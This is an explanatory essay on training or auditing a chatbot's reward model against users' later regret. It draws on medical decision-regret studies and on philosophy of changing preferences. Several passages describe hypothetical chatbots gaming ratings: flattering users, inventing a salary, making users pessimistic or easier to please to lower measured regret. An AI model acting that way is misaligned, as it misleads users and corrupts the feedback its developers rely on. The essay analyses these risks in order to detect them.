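The most ambitious option is to train the chatbot's reward model directly on late verdicts. This removes the need for a surrogate but requires many answers. Liang and colleagues used 11,000 comparisons to train each small chatbot in their simulated shop. A developer would have to contact 550,000 people to get that many late answers at a 2% response rate, and personal advice would probably require more because it is far more varied than shopping.

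The developer can instead keep a fast reward model and use late verdicts to audit it, following up on a random sample of conversations to check whether people later endorse the answers that scored highly. About 1,000 representative replies are enough to estimate a regret rate to within three percentage points. In the earlier example, the audit would show that 35% of the flattering chatbot's users who gave high ratings have regrets, not the 20% predicted from the old data.

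Recalibration means using that result to correct the reward model, which would then correctly predict 40% regret. But this corrects only the average. To favour good advice over flattery, the reward model also has to learn which highly rated answers people regret, such as those that agreed with the user without asking any questions. Learning this takes more follow-ups. The developer also has to repeat the audit, because further training may lead the system to earn undeserved ratings in another way.

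For chatbots, the evidence currently favours audits and recalibration over training mainly on late verdicts. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a few long experiments can show whether a surrogate works, but learning a good one from experiments takes many more, which few companies have. Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers have validated them. These are recommendations rather than results, and no study discussed here compared the two approaches on a chatbot.

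Direct training makes more sense where outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers, as with restaurant recommendations. Some evidence also supports training on a well-built prediction of a late outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) examined a company's decisions about individual customers. Decisions optimised for revenue from the first six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Decisions based on a surrogate index, which predicts long-term revenue, gave similar results to decisions based on actual revenue over 18 months, though Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

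A developer who audits twenty versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best result is optimizing for the audit result. This is much weaker optimization than training on the verdicts thousands of times, and a second audit with new users would reveal most of the error it introduces. A year-long audit may finish after the chatbot has been retired, but the developer can still use the results to correct the reward model that trains the next one.

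## What has medicine learned from measuring decision regret?

A developer who checks advice against people's later judgments of it needs a question that means the same thing every time. Since 2003, medical researchers have used a standard questionnaire to ask patients whether they regret an operation, a drug or a test. They have also followed some groups of patients for 14 or 15 years using other questions, far longer than anyone could have followed the users of a chatbot.

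### Five statements and a score

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* contains five statements about one past decision. Patients rate each from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Paraphrased, the statements are that the decision was right, that the patient regrets it, that they would make it again, that it caused them a lot of harm, and that it was wise.

Agreeing with the statements about regret and harm means more regret, while agreeing with the other three means less. Researchers therefore reverse the answers to those two, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4, and then calculate

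Score = 25 × (average answer − 1).

The score runs from 0 (no regret) to 100. Suppose a man had a knee operation that left him with a stiff leg:

| Statement | His answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was right | Agree | 25 |
| I regret it | Disagree | 25 |
| I would do it again | Neither | 50 |
| It caused a lot of harm | Agree | 75 |
| It was wise | Agree | 25 |
| Average | | 40 |

A score of 40 is high by the standards of most studies, although this man thinks his decision was right and wise. A patient who agrees with the favourable statements and disagrees with the others, but never "strongly", also scores 25 without reporting any regret.

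Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested the questions on four groups of patients who had made different decisions. They first checked whether the five answers go together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for five statements with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = 5r / (1 + 4r).

Cronbach's alpha was between 0.81 and 0.92, which implies an average correlation between items of roughly 0.46 to 0.70. Patients with more regret were also less satisfied with their decision, had felt more torn when making it and rated their quality of life somewhat lower. Patients who had changed their decision had much higher regret scores than those who had not.

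These tests show that the scale measures a coherent attitude. They can't show that it matches patients' reflective preferences, which nobody can observe.

### What does a low average mean?

Most patients report little regret. A 2016 systematic review covered 59 studies that had used the scale for real health decisions. The overall average was 16.5, and half of the studies' reported averages were below 14.3. The most common predictors of regret were feeling torn about the decision, dissatisfaction with it, poor physical health afterwards and anxiety.

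But averages vary widely. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* surveyed patients two weeks after they saw a doctor. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* (2025) surveyed 108 men with prostate cancer, typically four years after treatment. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* (2025) asked 1,373 Canadians about their most difficult decision.

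| Patients | Average | Score of 0 | 5 to 25 | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 11.7 | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Radiotherapy | 11 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Chronic pain | 28.8 | 15.7% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

*Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret in colorectal chemotherapy* (2026) reports an average regret score of 52.5. Patients with lower incomes had more regret, which the researchers attribute mainly to fewer treatment options and less access to information.

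*Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* states that no threshold for clinically important regret has been validated. The primary care researchers describe scores of 30 or more as moderate to strong regret, and the radiotherapy researchers describe scores above 25 as strong regret. Scores from fully completed questionnaires rise in steps of five, so both descriptions cover the same scores.

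A low average can also hide a small group with serious regret. If 88% of patients score 5 and 12% score 60, the average is 11.6, almost the same as in the primary care study. A developer who looked only at the average could not distinguish these patients from a group who all scored about 12.

The low scores have several possible explanations. Doctors may have prevented the worst choices, or the options may have been about equally good. Patients may also have accepted whatever happened, and the unhappiest ones may not have answered. Because any of these could produce the same average, a developer can't tell from it whether a different treatment would have suited a patient better.

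Low scores also make treatments harder to compare, because a better treatment has little room to reduce regret. With a typical standard deviation of 15, researchers need about 390 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

### Prostate cancer and disappointed expectations

A man whose prostate cancer has not spread can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and active surveillance, which means having regular tests and starting treatment only if the cancer progresses. *Association of Treatment Modality, Functional Outcomes, and Baseline Characteristics With Treatment-Related Regret* (Wallis, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,072 American men for five years after diagnosis. It used another 0-to-100 scale, specific to prostate cancer, and counted a score of 40 or more as regret.

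| Treatment | Men | Regret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1,136 | 16% |
| Radiotherapy | 667 | 11% |
| Active surveillance | 269 | 7% |

The men chose their treatments, so the groups already differed before treatment. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and cancer risk, the odds of regret were 2.4 times as high after surgery as under surveillance. When they also adjusted for how the men were doing afterwards, the ratio fell to 1.73 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the extra regret therefore seems to come from the effects of surgery, particularly on sexual function.

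A system trained on the overall figures would learn to favour surveillance. But *Treatment-Related Regret Among Men With Localized Prostate Cancer Journal Club* (Wallis and Klaassen, 2021) reports that among men with high-risk cancer, the odds of regret after radiotherapy were only 0.12 times the odds under surveillance. Few high-risk men choose surveillance, so this estimate is probably imprecise, but a reward model that ignored cancer risk could still learn to give these men dangerous advice.

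The strongest predictors of regret were unmet expectations. Men who felt that the treatment had worked less well than they expected had 5.4 times the odds of regret, and men who felt that the side effects were worse than expected had 5.8 times the odds. If 10% of men whose side effects matched their expectations had regrets, an odds ratio of 5.8 would imply about 39% among men whose side effects were worse than expected.

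However, the men made these comparisons after five years, in the same survey that asked about regret. A man who regrets his operation may remember expecting more from it than he actually did. Wallis and Klaassen suggest that better counselling before treatment could reduce regret. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to record expectations before treatment.

Regret scores were generally similar after three and five years, so the researchers would have learned little about the group as a whole by waiting the extra two years. *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret Among Patients With Localized Prostate* (2025) also cites a separate group of American men, 14.6% of whom had regrets 15 years after diagnosis, compared with 13% in the study by Wallis and colleagues. In its own sample, men with more health problems before treatment were more likely to have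 regrets a year later. That could mean the treatment suited them less well, or that people in poor health look back on many decisions less happily.

### Sterilization and changed lives

A woman may be content with a decision for years, then regret it when her life changes. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST) followed women who had an operation to close their fallopian tubes. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* reports that 20.3% of the women in CREST who were 30 or younger at the time of the operation regretted it within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those who were older.

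These figures aren't directly comparable with those for prostate cancer. "Within 14 years" counts women who regretted the operation at any point in that period, so the percentage can't fall with longer follow-up. The prostate figures count only men who had regrets at the five-year survey. If 5% of women express regret in each of five surveys, the share who have ever expressed it could be anywhere from 5%, if they are the same women every time, to 25%, if they are different women every time. A developer who reports a regret rate should say whether it counts people who ever expressed regret or only those who did at a particular time.

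The measured rate of regret also depends on what researchers ask. They can ask women who have had a tubal sterilization whether they want more children or whether they want the operation reversed, or they can count the women who come to a clinic for a reversal. Clinic records miss women who want a reversal but can't afford one. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (2026) reports that, in the latest national survey, almost one in five women who had had the operation wanted it reversed.

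That study warns against treating these wishes only as individual mistakes. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, limits when women can have the operation by imposing a 30-day waiting period. Women who had received little information about other contraceptives also tended to have more regrets. Some women may therefore regret the options they had more than the choice they made, and it would be wrong to train a system to treat that choice as the mistake.

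Regret was also more common among women who wanted children with a new partner. A woman of 28 can't know that she will meet someone else at 36, so her decision may have been reasonable when she made it. About four in five of the younger women in CREST did not regret the operation within 14 years. A chatbot that learned from these labels to discourage every woman under 30 would be wrong about most of them. Its developer might never find out, because a survey of women who had the operation leaves out those who wanted it and didn't get it.

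### Process, option and outcome

A patient can regret how she made a decision, which option she chose or how it turned out. In *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011) reviewed 32 articles that developed or used regret questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires don't measure regret comprehensively and that researchers need to be clearer about why they are measuring it. Szproch and Maguire later reviewed 72 studies of regret after cancer treatment and likewise pointed out that the three kinds of regret can occur separately.

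Four of the five statements in the Decision Regret Scale mainly concern the option, and the one about harm concerns the outcome. None covers whether the patient had enough information or felt rushed. The man with the stiff knee scores 40 largely because of the harm, but his total doesn't show this.

van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues, in *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret*, developed separate scales for a trial with 240 Dutch patients. They asked about the process two weeks after the decision, before treatment had started, so that the results of the treatment couldn't colour the answers. They had good reason to do this, since earlier research had found that patients remembered the decision as easier when their treatment had gone well. They asked about the option and the outcome 6 and 12 months after treatment.

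After a year, the men's average answer was 2.9 out of 5 when asked whether they regretted the side effects, but only 1.5 when asked whether they regretted the choice. Urinary problems were also much more closely related to regret about the side effects than to regret about the choice. The men could evidently dislike what had happened to them and still stand by their decision.

The process scale was less successful at measuring regret. Its correlation with an existing measure of feeling informed was −0.97, so the two measured almost the same thing. This is expected, since most of the scale's statements are about information and weighing pros and cons. A developer would still find the answers useful, but should probably call them ratings of information.

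*Longitudinal regret and information satisfaction after deciding* reports another Dutch trial, in which 15% of men with prostate cancer regretted their treatment choice after a year, while 36% were dissatisfied with the information they had received. Many patients must therefore have been unhappy with the information without regretting their choice, and a developer who asked only about regret would have missed their dissatisfaction.

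### Better decisions with the same regret

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options for a health decision, with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. In the trial by van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues, most patients given the aid learned from it that surgery and radiotherapy control their prostate cancer about equally well. Which treatment is better depends on the man, because the side effects differ. The aid reported that 70 in 100 men have few or no erections two years after surgery, compared with 35 to 40 after radiotherapy, while severe bowel problems affect 2 in 100 after surgery and 9 in 100 after radiotherapy.

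*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials. It compares people who used decision aids with people who received usual care, across 209 trials with 107,698 participants.

| Measure | Effect of decision aids | Plausible range | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 higher | 107 |
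| Informed choices that match the person's values | 1.75 times as common | 1.44 to 2.13 times | 21 |
| Regret | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |

The reviewers have high confidence in the results for knowledge and regret and moderate confidence in the result for matching choices. They list regret among the adverse outcomes because some doctors feared that giving patients more information and responsibility would increase their regret. The regret result is reassuring on that point, but a developer who judged the aids only by whether they reduced regret would probably have dropped them.

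One possible reason better choices didn't reduce regret more is that the benefit is real but reaches too few patients to show clearly in an average. Suppose 30% of people make an informed choice that matches their values under usual care, and 52.5% do with a decision aid. The aid then helps 22.5% of people. If each of them had 5.5 points less regret, the average would fall by only 1.2 points, which is what the reviewers found.

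The aids might also have opposite effects on different people. Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues describe one theory that people regret a careful decision less because they can justify it, and another that people who take more responsibility for a choice blame themselves more if it goes badly. In their trial, a decision aid made no clear difference to regret overall. Among men with serious side effects, those who had used the aid scored 17.8 on the Decision Regret Scale, compared with 23.9 for those who had not. This difference favours the first theory but could be due to chance.

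### Why medicine doesn't rely on regret

In *Establishing the Effectiveness* (2012), a chapter of the international standards for decision aids, Sepucha, Thomson and colleagues define a good decision as one that matches the patient's informed values and that the patient carries out. They mention regret only as one of many related measures.

To judge a decision, researchers test patients' knowledge with factual questions, since people who feel well informed may not be. They also ask patients what matters most to them, then calculate how well the chosen treatment fits those goals. A man who cares most about his sex life, knows the risks and chooses radiotherapy has made a good decision by this standard, even if the outcome is bad.

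Sepucha and colleagues give several reasons for not judging a decision by the patient's later health. Decision aids are for choices with more than one reasonable option, so usually no treatment is clearly superior. Patients also differ in how they weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. And because a treatment's outcome is uncertain, people should judge the decision by the odds when it was made. Sepucha and colleagues also report an argument that hindsight bias makes any measurement after treatment suspect.

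Researchers disagree about how to calculate whether a choice matches a person's values, and a 2009 review cited in the chapter found large differences between methods. A patient can also make a choice that matches the values he states today and still be disappointed, if he is wrong about how much he will mind a side effect. Measuring regret can reveal that kind of mistake, so it is still worth doing.

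### What carries over to chatbots

Fixed wording would be easy to adopt. The Ottawa institute lets researchers use its scale for free but not change it, except to add the decision or condition they are studying. This means they can't reword the statements until they get the answers they want, as some social media platforms have done with their surveys. The terms also forbid profiting from the scale, so a chatbot company would probably need permission or a scale of its own.

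It would also have to validate the scale on its own users. In *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* (2026), a Chinese version that had worked well elsewhere had an alpha of only 0.40. By the formula above, the average correlation between the statements was about 0.12, so they were hardly measuring the same thing.

Recording expectations beforehand would be even more useful. Before the woman accepts the job, the developer could ask how long she expects the commute to take and how much she expects to enjoy the work. If she says 30 minutes and it takes 70, the developer can check whether the chatbot gave her the 30-minute estimate, without relying on her memory a year later.

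If regret depends heavily on disappointed expectations, a chatbot trained to minimise regret can do so by making users pessimistic. It could tell someone considering a job to expect a dreadful commute and a difficult boss, so that she would be pleasantly surprised if she took it. Recording users' expectations would help to expose this, because their forecasts would turn out too gloomy on average.

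The Dutch trial's schedule would suit career advice well. After the user decides but before she starts work, the developer could ask her whether the chatbot covered what she needed to know. It could then ask about the choice and the results after 6 and 12 months. It could also test her knowledge of the offer before she decides, as researchers do with patients.

Other parts of the medical approach depend on conditions that don't hold for chatbots. Wallis and colleagues recruited men through cancer registries, which record people's diagnoses, and could find out which treatment each man had received. No registry lists people who asked a chatbot whether to change jobs, and the developer often won't know what they did next. Medical researchers also usually know the main options, while someone unhappy at work might resign, retrain, move abroad or ask for changes to their current job.

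PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a guide to using a regret scale in research, recommends the scale for a single, distinct decision and describes it as a poor fit for a continuing process such as a treatment plan. Much chatbot use is also a continuing process. A student who gets homework help every evening for a year never makes one decision that a survey could ask about. Most other requests are too minor for people to rate the scale's five statements about them, and if people did, the scores would probably be close to zero for good and bad answers alike.

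Asking people about regret can also harm them. Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, describe a patient who had chosen between operations for breast cancer and began to feel regret because the researchers asked her about it. A research team that works closely with patients can notice this and talk to them, but a company that emails a million users to ask about decisions such as divorce probably won't.

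## Does the later self have authority over earlier preferences?

A woman who regrets her sterilization because she now wants a child with a new partner may not have learned anything new about the operation. Even if her regret is sincere and accurately measured, it can be unclear whether she made a mistake or wants something different now. A developer who trains on later verdicts treats them as corrections to earlier preferences, and so needs a reason to trust the later self over the earlier one.

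### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by predicting how they will look back on a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realises that tomorrow she would be glad she had worked, and concludes that she should work. Applied to the job offer, the argument runs:

1. If I take the job, I will be glad I did.
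2. By then I will be at least as well placed to judge as I am now.
3. I should want now what I will reasonably want when I am at least as well placed to judge.
4. So I should take the job.

Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, regardless of mood. The second premise rules out cases such as taking a drug that makes people happy with terrible decisions. Training on hindsight labels extends the argument to other people, because the developer finds out what earlier users were glad they did and trains the chatbot to recommend it to the next person.

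The woman's later self could be a better judge because she knows more about the job, or because she has come to care about the right things. The case for deferring to her is much stronger if only her knowledge has changed.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a principle called Desire Reflection. It requires that how much a person wants something now should equal how much she expects, on average, to want it later:

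D(now) = E[D(later)].

Suppose the woman will find out next month whether the new company lets people work from home. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it does, in which case the job would be worth five points more to her than staying. Otherwise it would be worth five points less. The principle implies that she should now value the job at 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point more than staying. If she values it at four points more, she is treating the 60% chance as though it were 90%.

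Breaking the principle can cost money. Suppose someone has a standing order for orange juice. Today he would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead in two days, but he knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to switch back. A merchant could charge him 20 cents for the juice he was going to get anyway. Arntzenius admits that the buyer could avoid this by refusing the first switch, but still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying.

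The paper's main argument needs only a weaker version, which says that new evidence alone should not produce a foreseeable reversal. To support it, Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with your beliefs and values, then learns something he is not allowed to tell you. He can only advise you what to do, and you should surely follow his advice. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is like that friend. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post, sketches a proof that a principle of this kind follows from the corresponding principle about beliefs, as long as the person changes her mind rationally in response to new information.

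However, the later self has to be in a good state to judge. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space. His future confidence gives him no reason to believe it now. The later self must also still know what the earlier one knew. After a year, the woman knows far more about the new office, but she has probably forgotten some of what the old one was like. She can judge the commute better than before, but she may be worse at comparing the two offices.

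Desire Reflection also concerns the verdict a person should expect to give, which can differ from the one she actually gives if she is unlucky. The average verdict of many people who were in her position is therefore a better guide to what she should have wanted than her own. This is probably the best philosophical justification for training on hindsight labels, but it assumes that those people's verdicts reflect what they learned rather than a change in what they wanted.

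### Different tastes and different ideals

Changed preferences sometimes deserve deference too. One of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today, but it would be silly to buy the trip for that reason, because he will probably not enjoy them at ninety. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that theories which base a person's reasons on her desires have trouble explaining why her future reasons already count. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, since future reasons have authority over present decisions in some cases but not all.

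It is harder to decide whether the later self has authority when a person's ideals have changed than when only their tastes have. In a story of Parfit's, which Pettigrew retells, a young Russian count is due to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks, because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals. Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, even though the person who received a promise can normally release the other from it. He concludes that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person to whom she made the promise.

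The young count is easy to side with because he wants to help poor farmers. If a miserly young count had instead made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he became a socialist at fifty, fewer people would insist that she keep her word. So the story may be stronger evidence that some values are better than others than that earlier values have special authority. Either way, a later preference does not automatically cancel an earlier one.

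### Being glad of a choice that was wrong

Harman argues that the third premise is false even when the later preference is entirely reasonable. Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited, even if she can see that waiting would have made her life better. She should still wait. She will come to prefer having had the baby because she loves the child, and she need not have learned anything or become a better judge in the meantime. Before she conceives, she does not love this child, so she does not yet have that reason.

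In Harman's other main example, parents decide against a cochlear implant, which would give their deaf baby some hearing. They will later love the person their child has become and be glad of their choice, but Harman thinks they should have chosen the implant. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, and many deaf people reject the assumption that it is worse to be deaf. The teenager example does not depend on that assumption.

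R. Jay Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that people who affirm an attachment at the centre of their lives, such as love for a child, are also committed to affirming what made it possible. They may then be unable to regret, on the whole, a decision that led to the attachment, even though the decision was unjustified when they made it and still is.

This is a practical problem for long follow-ups. Suppose the woman has a child two years after changing jobs. Had she stayed, she would almost certainly have conceived at a different time and had a different child. She can hardly wish for that, even if the chatbot invented the salary that persuaded her to move. A survey after ten years would reach many parents like her, so the labels could become less informative about the advice as people's lives come to depend on its consequences.

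Asking how glad people are doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she decides against it, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine that child not existing. A reward model trained on the strength of these feelings would learn to recommend having the fifth child.

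Harman nevertheless considers gladness good evidence in most cases, because people are usually glad of a choice when it turned out well. Gladness is not good evidence when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A survey could check for some of this by asking what people are glad about, since an answer like "I found a better train" supports the advice much more than "I would never have had my son".

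### Choices that change the standards

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines choices that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Becoming a parent is a standard example. Someone without children can't fully imagine what parenthood will be like for her, so she can't properly weigh it against staying childless. Once she is a parent, she judges the decision by values that parenthood gave her. Paul suggests she could base the choice on whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

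An ordinary job can have a milder effect of this kind. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training changes recruits' values to fit the work, and that the fit isn't just due to conformists choosing to join. A police officer who says after five years that the career suits him may be right, but the career has also changed the values he judges it by.

It therefore helps to ask people who chose differently. The table shows how a developer might read the verdicts of two groups of users with similar job offers:

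| Users who moved | Users who stayed | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Glad | Regretful | Moving was probably better |
| Regretful | Glad | Staying was probably better |
| Glad | Glad | Both options were good, or people came to value whichever they chose |
| Regretful | Regretful | Both options were bad, or each choice turned people against it |

The last row sounds strange, but Pettigrew gives an example of it. Cheragh could write a novel that would meet her current literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

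A developer that surveys only the users who moved can't tell the first row from the third. Even when people would be glad either way, one option may still be better. The fourteen-year-old would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. Harman points out that being glad either way doesn't make it reasonable for her to have a baby now.

The first two rows are more informative, because the two groups agree about which option was better. None of Harman's examples counts against choosing an option that people would be glad to have taken and would regret having missed. She leaves open whether a counterexample could exist. It would require something like the reverse of love, an aversion that makes it reasonable to regret the right choice.

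### Weighing past, present and future selves

If neither set of values is clearly better, a person could try to take both into account. Pettigrew suggests that someone facing such a choice should think of herself as a collective, made up of the different selves she has been, is and will be. For questions of fact, she should use her current beliefs, since these can already take account of what she expects to learn. For values, she should take a weighted average:

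Value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃.

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ measure how much her past, present and future selves value the life that the option leads to, and the weights add up to 1. Beliefs and values are treated differently because all the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the present self makes the best estimate she can. But they want different things from life, and a future self could reasonably complain if her wishes had no weight.

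In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri has to choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She values independence too much to admire police work, but she knows the training would probably change that.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Conservation work is worth 6 whatever the weights. If her future self as a police officer has weight w, police work is worth

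2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,

which is more than 6 only if w is above one quarter. With equal weights of one third, she should join the police, which scores 7.3. If her future self gets a weight of only 0.2, police work scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

Pettigrew rejects equal weights for all of a person's selves as a general rule, because they can imply that someone in an oppressive society should learn to like it when she could have helped to change it. He proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the person's present ones, who share more of her memories and beliefs, or who made sacrifices that benefit her. On this view, the older Russian count would have limited influence over the young one's decision.

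Giving a later self less weight the more it differs from the earlier one protects people from selling out, but it can also discount a later self who has improved. A cruel young man who expects to become kinder could discount his later self for being too different. The weights are also hard to choose, and survey data would not settle them.

The calculation also assumes that both selves use the same scale. If police officers use bigger numbers, so that her future self's 18 corresponds to only 10 on Aneri's present scale, her future self would need a weight above one half to change the decision. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put the selves on a common scale, but a developer can't assume that four stars means the same to someone before and after five years in the police.

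The result can even depend on how finely someone describes the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he divides adoption into two cases, in which the child turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, its score falls to 0 and the recommendation reverses, because the parent's future values vary with what he learns about the child. Pettigrew believes his theory can deal with the problem, but it complicates any attempt to calculate a correct label.

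His theory also implies that regret and satisfaction can point in opposite directions. Suppose a restaurant offers two menus, each starting with a pill that changes the diner's tastes:

| Menu | Enjoyment of lemon sorbet | Enjoyment of chocolate ice cream | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 8 | 9 | Lemon sorbet |
| Pill B | −9 | −8 | Chocolate ice cream |

The example is Pettigrew's, but the numbers are invented. The diner should obviously choose the first menu and enjoy the sorbet, even though he will wish he had got the ice cream. On the second menu he would hate his dessert but still be glad it wasn't the sorbet. His survey answers would therefore favour the second menu if the question were "Would you rather have had the other dessert?" and the first if it were "How much did you enjoy it?"

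Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is mistaken, even in Harman's example of the evening's work, because it compares two outcomes by the values that only one of the choices produces. He thinks people should instead compare how much they would value each outcome if they had chosen it. That comparison is also risky for a developer, though, because a system that learns only from satisfaction can succeed by making people easier to please.

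### Consent after the fact

Whether later approval can justify overriding someone's wishes is a question from the older debate about paternalism, which means interfering with people's freedom for their own good. In *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, Dworkin describes a parent's interference as a wager that the child will eventually recognise its wisdom. He calls this future-oriented consent.

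For adults, Dworkin relies mainly on restrictions that rational people would agree to in advance. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so they were right to disobey him. Dworkin also notes that people are more willing to accept interference when someone is wrong about the facts than when they disagree with his values. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float upwards, most people would hold him back. They are less sure what to do about a driver who knows the risks of not wearing a seat belt but says that fastening it is too much trouble. After a serious accident, the driver would probably admit that it was not much trouble. But predicting that he will change his mind about what matters is different from correcting a factual mistake like the first man's.

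Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argues that the justification for paternalism rests on people's actual consent, including consent they give afterwards. If that is right, a chatbot might be justified in steering users towards choices they will later approve of.

One objection is that approval isn't the same as consent. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river. Neither knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad the prankster threw it and still demand compensation. Similarly, the woman can be glad she took the job and still object that the chatbot lied to her about it. Chwang thinks consent after the fact requires something closer to not minding what the other person did. He defends the idea partly by pointing out that consent in advance has similar weaknesses, since wishful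 thinking can distort it much as nostalgia can distort a later judgment.

A more serious objection is that an intervention can itself produce the later approval. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. The patient may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but this doesn't justify the treatment. Howard explains that the justification would be circular, since she would approve only because of the treatment that her approval is supposed to justify.

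Howard adds that this can't rule out every case in which an intervention leads to its own approval. A child who has to take piano lessons may later be glad of them because they taught him to appreciate music. He can give reasons for his view that don't depend on someone having planted it in him. Howard proposes separating such cases from the psychiatrist's by considering how the person would feel in each relevant possible future. She retells a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs so that he would walk comically. The father might have predicted this gratitude correctly, but he should also have asked what a son with unbroken legs would have thought of the idea.

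A lack of later approval doesn't prove that an intervention was wrong either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives the example of stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge. If he then condemns the interference, nobody should stop him again, but stopping him the first time was still right if nobody knew he would object.

The debate suggests that people's later judgments of their jobs may help a chatbot's developer learn which jobs suit people, but don't justify the chatbot misleading anyone into taking one.

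### Which changes of verdict are corrections?

Suppose two users each raise their rating of the same career advice from two stars to four after a year. One has found an express train that halves her commute. The other has learned nothing new about the job but now cares more about promotion than about free evenings.

| View | She found a faster train | She cares more about promotion |
|---|---|---|
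| Arntzenius | Defer to what she could expect to learn | The weaker principle doesn't require deference |
| Harman | Usually good evidence | Depends on why her preference changed |
| Paul | Good evidence about the commute | The job may have changed the standard she uses |
| Pettigrew | Use the new information | Give weight to both sets of values |
| Howard | Good evidence about the commute | Ask what she would have thought had she stayed |

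These views broadly agree about the train, so the developer should replace the old rating with the new one if nothing else has changed. They disagree about promotion, which leaves the developer with two judgments from the same person and no agreed rule for choosing between them.

A developer could at least find out which kind of change has occurred. Before the woman decides, the chatbot could ask how much she cares about pay and free time. A year later, a survey could ask how each has turned out and whether she is glad she moved. Suppose pay is three points better than in her old job and free time is two points worse. If she originally weighted pay at 30% and free time at 70%, the move scores 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2, or −0.5. If she now weights pay at 70% and free time at 30%, the same outcomes score 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2, or 1.5.

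The developer could then train the chatbot to predict how a job will affect people's pay and free time, and let each new user decide how much weight to give each. The chatbot could also tell her that many people who took such jobs came to care more about promotion, so that she would know this before accepting, whether she might welcome the change or dread it.

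## Can later satisfaction be a product of adaptation or influence?

A woman who no longer minds losing her free evenings may have discovered that promotion matters more to her. Or she may have stopped wanting them because she never gets any, or because the chatbot kept telling her that ambitious people don't need them. Her four-star rating would be the same in all three cases, but it is good evidence for the advice only in the first.

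### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He argues against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet by that standard, he loses nothing when they are kept from him.

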